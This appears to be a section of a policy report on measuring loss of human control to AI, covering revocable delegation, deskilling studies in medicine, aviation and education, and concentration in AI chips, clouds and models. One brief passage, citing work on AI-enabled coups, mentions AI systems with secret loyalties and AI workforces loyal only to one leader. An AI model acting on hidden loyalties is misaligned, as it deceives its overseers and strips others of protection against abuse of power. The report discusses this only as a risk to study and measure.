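People often delegate to one another without losing control. A minister who lets officials issue parking permits can still change the policy or dismiss the officials. Similarly, people do not lose authority that they give to a faithful AI system and can take back. If each AI member of the five-person committee voted exactly as its human predecessor would have, no outcome would change, but the number of all-human coalitions would still fall from ten to zero. That drop would greatly exaggerate the loss of authority.

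AI delegates might increase people's influence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests that AI could help voters decide on far more ballot initiatives than they have time to study, perhaps hundreds at once. A citizen who now votes for a representative every few years could then have a say in individual policies.

Many people seem to distinguish getting AI help with a decision from handing the decision over. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), 70.6 per cent said that AI should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8 per cent that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. Yet 77.2 per cent said that a personalised AI report on what a community decision would mean for their household would make them more likely to participate. The survey measured attitudes, and respondents may behave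 differently when a system is convenient.

The objection is sound only if the delegate is both faithful and revocable, and each condition needs evidence.

Small errors by AI proxies can change the result of a vote if they all favour the same side. Suppose a million voters use AI proxies and divide evenly on a proposal. If the proxies mistake 5 per cent of opponents for supporters and make no other errors, they represent 97.5 per cent of voters correctly, but the proposal passes by 525,000 votes to 475,000 instead of tying. To detect this, election officials could ask a random sample of voters to decide some questions before seeing their proxy's choice, and check whether the differences between voters and proxies favour one side. The order matters because the experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues suggests that people who see the AI's view first may adopt it as their own.

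An AI system with delegated authority may also serve the wrong person. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that leaders of an institution could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, or that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A president who replaced thousands of civil servants with obedient AI could revoke its authority at any time, but everyone else would lose the protection of officials who can refuse orders.

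One way to represent this loss is to measure each person's power and combine the results. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes such a measure, in which adding an all-powerful person does not change the total and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total. The president's new power would therefore do little to offset what others lost. Individual power is hard to estimate outside a mathematical model, whereas anyone with a committee's membership list and voting rules can count its coalitions.

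Revocability can also weaken while the legal right to revoke stays the same. For example, competitive pressure could leave a bank legally free to take lending decisions back from its AI system but unable to afford to. An organisation can start by recording, for each type of decision, who may revoke the AI's authority, what revoking it would cost, how long it would take, and when somebody last did it. If nobody ever has, the first two or three entries are guesses, and only an exercise in which people take the work back can replace them with measurements.

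## Measuring skills that people lose or never acquire

Whether people could take a decision back from an AI system depends partly on whether enough of them can still make it without help. A profession can lose that ability in three ways. Experienced members get worse because they stop practising, newcomers never learn the skill, or the people who could teach it leave. Each loss calls for a different statistic:

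| Loss | Whom to measure | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Decay from disuse | The same experienced people, several times | Change in unaided scores, compared with similar people who don't use AI |
| Skill never acquired | Newcomers at the same stage of training, year after year | Share who reach a fixed standard without AI |
| Loss of teachers | Everyone in the organisation or profession | Number who meet the standard and could train others, by age |

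A drop in the average score doesn't show whether people lost skills, never acquired them, or left and were replaced by less skilled people. Suppose an office has ten experts who score 90 on an unaided test and ten newcomers who score 60, so the average is 75. The average falls to 72 if the experts slip to 84, if the next group of newcomers reaches only 54, or if two experts retire and newcomers replace them. The office would need more practice in the first case, better training in the second, and more experts in the third.

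### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

The best-known evidence of skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

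The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations done without AI in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Something other than AI could explain the drop in detection. The study had no comparison centres that never used AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. Detection was still lower after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but for more than a third of patients they did not know the reason for the examination. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), although these were too rare to measure the rate precisely.

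The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the study can't show whether their skill would have returned once they stopped. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, took the AI away altogether. In their Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

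| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The apparent improvement from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent almost disappears when the analysis adjusts for differences between doctors, because some of those who found the fewest polyps did few examinations in the last phase.

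The trial makes a large, permanent loss unlikely but can't exclude a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a true fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. They also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Because every doctor used AI, the trial can't show how much the less experienced ones would have improved over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases if they hadn't used it.

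Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI stayed steady, though ordinary improvement over that time could hide a loss. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found it only in the Polish study.

In a letter with the same title as that study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a less worrying interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably points out polyps, doctors may put less effort into spotting them and more into inspecting hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do next. They recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI as separate indicators.

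In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and raise a problem for trials of AI. If doctors get worse at unaided work once their clinic adopts AI, the control group in a trial gets worse too, which makes AI look more useful. Suppose a clinic's detection rate was 28 per cent before AI, and is now 30 per cent with AI and 22 per cent without it. A trial would report a benefit of 8 percentage points, which measures the clinic's dependence on AI, although its detection rate is only 2 points higher than before it adopted AI.

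### What pilots remembered

Researchers have studied automation and skill in aviation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills "tend to stick around" once learned well, whereas cognitive skills require people to stop and think.

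The study compared different skills rather than testing the same pilots at different times, so it can't show how much any skill had declined. Park and colleagues, whose model of skill loss appeared earlier, nevertheless treat a 38 per cent failure rate on some tasks as a 38 per cent decline over about 20 years. They assume that nearly every pilot would once have passed.

The distinction between manual and cognitive skills is still useful for designing tests. A test of only how well pilots handle the controls would probably miss the skills most at risk. The same may be true of tests that cover a surgeon's manual skill but not judgement, or a programmer's typing but not debugging.

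### Students and programmers who learned with AI

Trainees can't forget what they have not yet learned, so a low score after practising with AI usually means that they learned less. Bastani and colleagues tested for this effect in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a randomised trial at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third with a version that gave hints instead of answers. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

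Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the textbook group but scored 17 per cent lower in the exam. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that the hint-giving version raised practice results by 127 per cent and that its users did about as well in the exam as the textbook group. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have judged both chatbots very successful.

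Park and colleagues use the 17 per cent gap to calculate how fast students forget. The gap is better interpreted as missed learning, because it is a difference between students who practised in different ways, not a change in the same students over time.

Professionals can miss out on learning in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. In a quiz without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, with the widest gap in debugging, according to Anthropic. The AI group was not significantly faster. Four of the 26 programmers without AI did not finish the second task, but their group still learned more, probably because they ran into more errors and had to fix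 them.

How participants used the assistant seemed to affect their scores. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, close to the group without AI, and took only two and a half minutes longer than the other four. But participants chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have been more likely to ask only about concepts.

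*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested what 55 students remembered immediately after a programming session and again later. In the first test, 24 per cent of AI users could not recall a single line of code, compared with 4 per cent of the other students. In the second, the figures were 41 and 4 per cent. Exact recall is a poor measure of programming skill, but the widening gap suggests that the AI users also retained less. The AI users had spent about a third less time on the tasks.

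In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. These records are better evidence than studies of a few dozen people on whether a generation is learning less. The researchers compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require students to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to the time they spent on graph problems. High school students showed a similar fall, and fifth-graders showed no detectable change.

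In supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. If students used to get 60 per cent right, they would now get about 53 per cent. The estimate, based on 6,698 answers, is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 44 per cent. The researchers also could not see which students had used AI. Still, the method is close to what is needed to measure skills that students never acquire, because it tests successive groups of students on comparable questions without AI.

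### When AI helps people learn

Some trials have found the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead and wrote better essays without AI. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

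Study time may explain much of the difference between this result and the ALEKS data. Both groups in the experiment studied for the same length of time, but the AI users spent less of it writing and more reading and searching for information. Students at home can instead use AI to finish early. If AI raised learning per hour by 10 per cent but cut study time by 27 per cent, students would learn about 20 per cent less overall. Time can't explain everything, though, because Shen and Tamkin's two groups of programmers took about equally long.

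Other studies also found gains or no harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that adults with less education did slightly better on a follow-up task after using AI, and those with more education did no worse. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) found no significant difference in how much mathematics people learned from hints written by ChatGPT and hints written by human tutors.

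Contractor and Reyes also cite a trial by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without AI, but not the work of junior lawyers. If this pattern is common, AI could make today's experts better while doing little to help junior people become experts.

### Why a drop after one session may not last

A low score straight after AI use may not reflect lasting damage. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a 17-point gap in the fractions experiment mentioned earlier, in which people lost their AI assistant without warning. That gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191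 with it, since the assistant could help weaker participants reach the threshold.

A second experiment screened people with an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank to 6 points (71 against 77 per cent). A third, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 points.

Part of the gap may reflect effort more than ability. Participants faced no penalty for skipping a question, and in the second experiment those who had lost their assistant skipped 10 per cent of the questions, compared with 7 per cent in the other group. They solved about 79 per cent of the questions they attempted, while the other group solved 83 per cent. Those who lost the assistant had used it for only 10 to 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

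Repeated tests could separate the possible explanations. The hypothetical figures below show how far AI users score behind a comparison group that never had AI:

| Explanation | Right after AI use | One week later | After a month of unaided practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People were briefly less willing to try | 6 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| People learned less but can catch up | 6 points | 6 points | 1 point |
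| People have a lasting disadvantage | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |

Immediate tests can't distinguish these cases, because the gap starts at 6 points in all of them. The few longer studies have mixed results. The advantage in Contractor and Reyes' trial shrank by almost half in a week, while the gap in students' recall of code grew. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse later. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pooled earlier studies and found no significant difference between short and long periods of AI use, but this doesn't rule out a difference. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial comes closest to testing whether professionals recover lost skills, but it detected no loss.

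The comparison group has to take every test too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy on new questions after using AI fell over several weeks. Everyone in the study used AI, so the researchers couldn't tell whether AI caused the decline. Taking a test also gives people practice, which can hide a loss if only the AI users take it repeatedly. Each round should use new questions of similar difficulty so people can't answer from memory.

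### Keeping AI out of the test

An unaided score means little if people can secretly use AI. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a clearer warning, about 25 per cent still did. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of participants' screens.

In the ALEKS data, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent under supervision but rose by 85 per cent without it. A ministry that relied on unsupervised online homework or tests would have concluded that a declining skill was improving.

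Employers could make a similar mistake if they judged staff by their everyday work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's performance on logic puzzles with AI systematically overestimated how well they did alone afterwards. Annual reviews based on AI-assisted output would therefore be a poor measure of what staff could do in an outage.

### From individuals to whole professions

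Most of these studies cover a few workplaces or groups of volunteers, so they can't show how much skill a country has. The OECD's PISA tests are representative but cover only 15-year-olds and general school subjects. The OECD also tests adults' literacy and numeracy about once a decade. Neither survey measures how many accountants could prepare accounts, or how many radiologists could read a scan, without AI.

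A profession could find out whether skills are declining among its members by giving a supervised test to a random sample of them. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 70 to 65 per cent, it would need to test about 1,400 people in each round. Retesting the same people would usually require fewer. A small profession could combine the test with the examinations its members already take to renew their licences.

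Testing only qualified members would miss people who never reached the standard. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that does not enforce any restriction on AI. Signs of AI use in practice were associated with slower improvement among users with no link to the major programming competitions, but not among those with one. The paper suggests that AI-free qualifying contests screen out people who let AI replace their practice. A survey of successful competitors could therefore show strong skills even if a growing number of beginners were failing to become good programmers.

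The number of experts also doesn't show how soon they will leave. Suppose two professions each have 1,000 people who can work and teach without AI, and each adds 20 a year. In the first, the experts' ages are evenly spread, and 25 retire each year. In the second, 60 retire each year because most are over 55. After ten years, the first profession has 950 experts left and the second has 600.

Recruitment figures can give an earlier warning. If a profession with eight years of training cuts its annual intake from 40 to 20, the number of training places falls immediately, but about 40 new experts can still qualify each year until the smaller groups finish. By the time a shortage became obvious, many of the experts who could have taught a larger intake might have retired.

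*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how such a decline might begin inside a firm. AI produces plausible work, managers conclude that they need fewer people, and the firm hires fewer juniors. Output does not fall, but the firm loses the mentoring and informal knowledge through which juniors become experts. The argument is conceptual, so it does not show how often this happens.

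Counts of training places also need to be combined with test results. If a profession trains 100 people a year and 80 of them reach the standard for unaided work, it gains 80 experts. If only 50 reach it because AI does most of their exercises, the yearly supply of new experts falls by more than a third, even though hiring has not changed.

### The dispute over junior hiring

Economists disagree about how much AI has reduced junior hiring. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in American payroll records that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing. The same year, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no significant effect on workers' earnings or hours in 11 occupations in Denmark. Both results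 could be right if firms respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, or if the American decline has other causes.

Companies' own explanations don't settle the question. Rohde cites Salesforce, which said it needed fewer new engineers and customer service staff because of AI. But a firm that is cutting costs may prefer crediting AI to admitting that business is slow. The wider American labour market was also weak in early 2026. Rohde cites official figures showing a loss of 92,000 jobs in February.

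Comparing junior and senior staff in the same firm and occupation removes only part of the effect of a downturn, because firms often stop recruiting before they dismiss experienced people. Researchers could also check whether junior hiring recovers when the economy does, and whether it falls most for the tasks that AI now performs.

A profession that trains fewer people will have a smaller stock of experts later, whether firms stopped hiring because of AI or because of high interest rates. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Temporary support for training places might be enough in a downturn. But if firms no longer need juniors' work, someone else may have to pay permanently for the practice that juniors used to get on the job.

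### Which skills people still need

Many lost skills are not worth keeping. Few people regret that office workers can no longer use a slide rule. Testing every old skill would also be expensive. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that skill reallocation becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

A practical way to choose is to ask whether people need a skill to check an AI system's work, repair the system or replace it. The benefits office from the earlier examples might reach these answers:

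| Skill | Purpose | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a decision misapplies the rules | Checking | Everyone who approves decisions |
| Tracing an error to its source in the system | Repair | A few specialists |
| Interviewing claimants and deciding claims from scratch | Replacement | Enough caseworkers to handle urgent claims |
| Wording standard letters | None of these | Nobody in particular |

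Each purpose needs its own measure. The office could report the share of approvers who can spot errors, the number of specialists, and how many claims its caseworkers could decide in a week without AI. Testing individuals can provide the first two figures, but the third requires an exercise involving the whole office.

Shen and Tamkin used similar reasoning to design their quiz. They tested debugging, code reading and concepts, which programmers need to supervise AI, and left out writing code because AI or a web search can easily correct syntax mistakes. The AI users fell furthest behind in debugging, which is worrying because it is the skill most directly useful for catching an AI system's mistakes.

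Some skills matter because people need them to learn others. Most adults rarely add fractions by hand, but Liu and colleagues point out that students need fractions to understand algebra. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* similarly warns that ultrasound trainees who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never learn to recognise its errors, although the review found no direct evidence that sonographers are losing skills.

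Other AI systems could take over some of the checking, and may do it better than people. An organisation could then keep less of its own checking skill, provided the second system doesn't share the first one's faults. Two copies of the same model might both accept the same wrong answer. People would still need to understand the work well enough to decide what the second system should check for.

The choice of which skills to keep in practice should also depend on how long they take to relearn. The office has no reason to make staff practise writing standard letters if they could relearn it in an afternoon. But if it takes five years to train someone to repair the payment system, the office should keep several people in practice at it, even when the system rarely fails.

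## Measuring concentration in the infrastructure AI runs on

People who lose the skill to do a job without AI depend more on the companies that supply it. If many organisations use the same few suppliers, one company's outage, bankruptcy or price rise can affect all of them at once. Engineers use the term "common-mode failure" for a single fault that disables many users of a shared system. The number of AI products on sale is a poor measure of this risk, because competing products often rely on the same data centres and chips.

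### The layers beneath an AI product

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers:

| Layer | Examples of suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, TSMC | The most concentrated layer |
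| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba | High, because data centres are expensive and customers find it costly to switch |
| Training data | Companies with many users, data brokers | Companies with more users collect more data, which helps them attract more users |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral | Tends to be high, because training a leading model costs so much |
| Applications | Software companies of all sizes | Varies by type of product |

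Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium also see concentration as hard to avoid. According to Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience*, they found that it "arises from underlying characteristics of AI provision", particularly in models and computing.

Suppliers that compete in one layer can depend on the same company in another. Nvidia and AMD compete to design AI chips, but both have relied on TSMC to manufacture their leading products. A buyer who splits an order between them may still depend on TSMC's factories.

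Failures also take effect at different speeds. Customers of a cloud provider lose service as soon as it goes down. If chip deliveries stop, existing data centres keep running, and the shortage builds up as demand grows and old chips wear out. For chips, a company's share of the installed total therefore matters as well as its share of recent sales. Suppose one company made 90 of the 100 units of computing power now in use, and a rival made the other 10. If each company then sells half of the next 20 units, the larger company's share of new sales is 50 per cent, but it made 100 of the 120 units in use, or 83 per cent.

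### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. For four companies with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market:

**HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000**

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a monopoly scores 10,000, and ten companies with equal market shares score 1,000. Since 2023, American merger guidelines have classed markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. In this example, that number is 3.3.

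Ownership can change the HHI. If the company with 30 per cent buys the one with 10 per cent, the shares become 40, 40 and 20, and the HHI rises to 3,600. An analyst who still counted the two separately would report 3,000.

The index can be misleading when an analyst applies it to only one layer. Suppose four model providers each have a quarter of the market, so the HHI for models is 2,500. All four run on the same cloud, so the HHI for cloud computing is 10,000. Customers can switch to another model if one provider fails, but a cloud failure would make all four models unavailable at once.

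Averaging the two scores would give 6,250, which describes neither risk. A more useful measure would be the share of customers who would lose service if a given company failed. That share is 25 per cent for each model provider and 100 per cent for the cloud provider.

Answering that question also shows whether backups exist, which the HHI does not measure. Suppose two clouds each handle half the work, and every model provider can move everything to either one at short notice. The HHI for cloud computing is 5,000, well above the American threshold, but the failure of one cloud would not interrupt anyone's work for long.

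### What the available market shares count

Official figures on AI market shares are scarce. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey UK financial firms about their top three providers of cloud services, models and data. The FSB describes these surveys as among the richest public sources on reliance on AI suppliers. In 2024, the three leading cloud companies accounted for about three quarters of cloud usage. The three leading model companies made up 44 per cent of the model providers that firms named, up from 18 per cent in 2022.

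Each company's share can't be calculated from these totals, but the totals limit the possible HHI. For a given total, the HHI is lowest when the three leaders are equal and every other company is tiny. That gives a minimum of 1,875 for cloud and about 645 for models in 2024. In 2022, the HHI for models was at most about 600, and reaching that would have required some 17 companies of nearly equal size. Concentration among the named model providers therefore rose, however the leaders divided their share.

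The rise may partly reflect differences between the surveys. The first came out just before ChatGPT, when many firms used "model" to mean a specialised tool for fraud or credit risk. The same firms may not have answered both times. The figures for models count how often firms named a provider, so a bank that tried a model in one small experiment could add as much to the total as one that used it to check every payment.

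Market shares can also be measured by spending. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of the country's spending on cloud infrastructure. Those two shares would add between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the HHI. But they cover every use of the cloud, from storing photographs to running payrolls, so the shares for AI could be quite different.

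For models, the choice of unit can change which company appears to lead. Suppose provider A processes 80 per cent of all tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and provider B processes 20 per cent, but B charges 16 times as much per token. B then receives 80 per cent of the revenue. The HHI is 6,800 on either basis, so the index would not show that the leading company had changed.

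### Critical functions and the time it takes to switch

Revenue, tokens and user numbers don't show what would stop working if a supplier failed. In the 2024 survey, UK financial firms rated only about 16 per cent of their third-party AI uses as highly material. The figure was 12 per cent for uses of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on.

A small supplier can matter a great deal if it serves the few critical uses. Suppose a group of banks has 100 AI applications, of which 16 are critical. One supplier provides ten of the 100, including eight of the critical ones. Its share is 10 per cent of all applications but 50 per cent of the critical ones. A supervisor who ranked suppliers by their share of all applications might never examine it.

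The time it takes to switch can matter even more than market share. The table compares two hypothetical markets, each with 100 banks, after one provider fails permanently:

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that used the failed provider | 80 | 25 |
| Time each needs to switch | 1 hour | 30 days |
| Total service lost | 80 bank-hours | 18,000 bank-hours |

Market A is far more concentrated, but its banks lose less than 1/200 as much service in the failure. A supervisor who could collect only one of these figures might do better to choose switching times.

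The remaining providers also need enough capacity to take on the failed provider's customers. If one of four equal providers fails, each of the other three has to handle a third more work. If a provider with 40 per cent of the market fails, its rivals together have to handle two thirds more. They may not be able to during a chip shortage, even if customers' software could switch in an hour.

### Whether rival models make the same mistakes

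Using several suppliers also helps less if their models get the same cases wrong. Suppose a bank uses one model to check another's decisions on 1,000 loan applications, and each model on its own would get 100 wrong:

| How the errors overlap | Both models wrong | Errors the second model could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10 | 90 |
| Half of the errors shared | 50 | 50 |
| All of the errors shared | 100 | 0 |

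Market shares would be identical in all three cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one of the leaderboards, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors. Larger and more accurate models did too, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

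This suggests that buying from two leading companies provides less protection than their separate ownership implies. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people taking the same test would probably also agree more often than chance. The 60 per cent figure also covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it does not show how common those cases are. Two models that are each wrong 2 per cent of the time and share four fifths of their errors would both be wrong in 1.6 per cent of cases. The bank would be safer with that pair than with two weaker models that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, which would both be wrong in 4 per cent of cases even if their errors were independent.

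An organisation could measure the overlap on its own test cases:

**overlap = share of cases both get wrong ÷ (first error rate × second error rate)**

A result of 1 means the errors are independent. In the loan example, sharing half the errors gives 0.05 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 5. The organisation should repeat the test whenever either supplier releases a new model. It could also compare each model's errors with those of its human reviewers, because people are a better check on AI if they make different mistakes.

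Shared models can also create risks across organisations. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes European Central Bank (ECB) research which found that firms using the same technology could face shared risks even if they used it for different tasks. For example, if one bank uses a model to score loans and another uses it to look for fraud, a fault in how the model reads foreign names could affect both.

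The FSB acknowledges that regulators have no direct measure of this problem in financial markets, such as stress tests of how different firms' models interact. As a proxy, it suggests tracking how many firms use each popular model, as well as the model's features and training data. In 2025 it saw little evidence that AI was making markets move together, though it cited a study that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading.

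### How financial regulators track suppliers

Financial regulators have more experience than most with this kind of measurement, because they already monitor banks' reliance on outside technology companies. The FSB suggests indicators in five areas, including these:

| Area | Suggested indicators |
|---|---|
| Use of outside suppliers | Share of AI applications that third parties provide; share that run outside the firm's premises |
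| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; number of critical applications from third parties |
| Concentration | Number of critical services that rely on one provider or a group of connected providers; market shares for models, hardware, infrastructure and data |
| Substitutability | Cost and time of switching; number of competitive providers; relative price and performance |
| Systemic importance | Number of systemically important firms whose critical operations rely on third-party AI; their share of the sector's assets |

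Almost all of these are stocks. The FSB also recommends collecting reports of incidents at AI suppliers, which are a flow.

Regulators collect few of these figures so far. In early 2025, the FSB received survey responses from 28 authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Fewer than half collected AI monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Some asked firms how many critical AI applications they had, but mostly relied on the firms' own judgement of what was critical. The FSB found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service.

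Inconsistent definitions make even simple figures hard to compare. When a firm adapts an outside company's model, it may report it as "third-party" or "internally developed". A bank that bought five of its ten models and adapted another three from outside suppliers could truthfully report its third-party share as 50 or 80 per cent.

The EU collects data more systematically. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how three EU authorities use the registers to identify critical suppliers. The authorities assess each supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. Suppliers can contest the assessment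 before the authorities decide.

In November 2025, the authorities designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The list also covers data centres, networks and specialist financial technology, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). It does not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable.

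Contract registers may underestimate reliance on model developers, because many banks use AI models through other companies' software. Suppose ten software companies each supply a tenth of the banks in a country, and all ten build their products on the same model. The HHI calculated from the banks' contracts would be 1,000, while the HHI for models would be 10,000. To find the shared model, regulators would have to trace each supplier's own suppliers, which the FSB calls one of the hardest parts of the supply chain to assess.

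Designating a supplier as critical gives regulators access to information, but it does not make the market less concentrated. According to Business Quarter, the authorities can investigate and inspect critical suppliers, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties, but banks remain responsible for their own continuity plans. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have over the American cloud companies.

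In *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, Walker (2026) writes that the first annual report under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to third parties. This figure counts incidents, so a very reliable supplier would hardly affect it, even if every bank depended on that supplier.

Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* reports that the ECB advises financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud providers and to plan fallbacks across several providers and regions. The mapping should come first, because a fallback can fail along with the system it is meant to replace. A faulty software update may reach all of a provider's data centres, including those in the backup region, and a second model provider may use the same cloud as the first.

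### A proposed index of power over AI

Market shares say little about what a company can make others do. To capture that, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose a broader measure based on the work of the political scientist Robert Dahl. They treat power as a relation between two parties and describe it with six components, shown here with a hypothetical cloud company and a university that rents computing power from it:

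| Component | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources the company could use | Data centres |
| Means | How it uses them | Threatening to raise prices |
| Scope | Which of the university's actions it can affect | Choice of research projects |
| Degree | How much it changes the probability of an action | The chance of dropping a project rises from 10 to 60 per cent |
| Cost to the company | What exerting the influence costs it | Lost goodwill and revenue |
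| Cost to the university | What the demand costs the university | Cancelled research, or the expense of moving to another cloud |

An HHI for cloud computing would cover at most part of the first row.

The proposal defines the last component inconsistently, as the cost of complying with a demand in one place and the cost of refusing it in another. The cost of refusing is closer to dependence. A university that could move to another cloud in a week can ignore the threat, while one with no alternative may have to give in even if complying is expensive.

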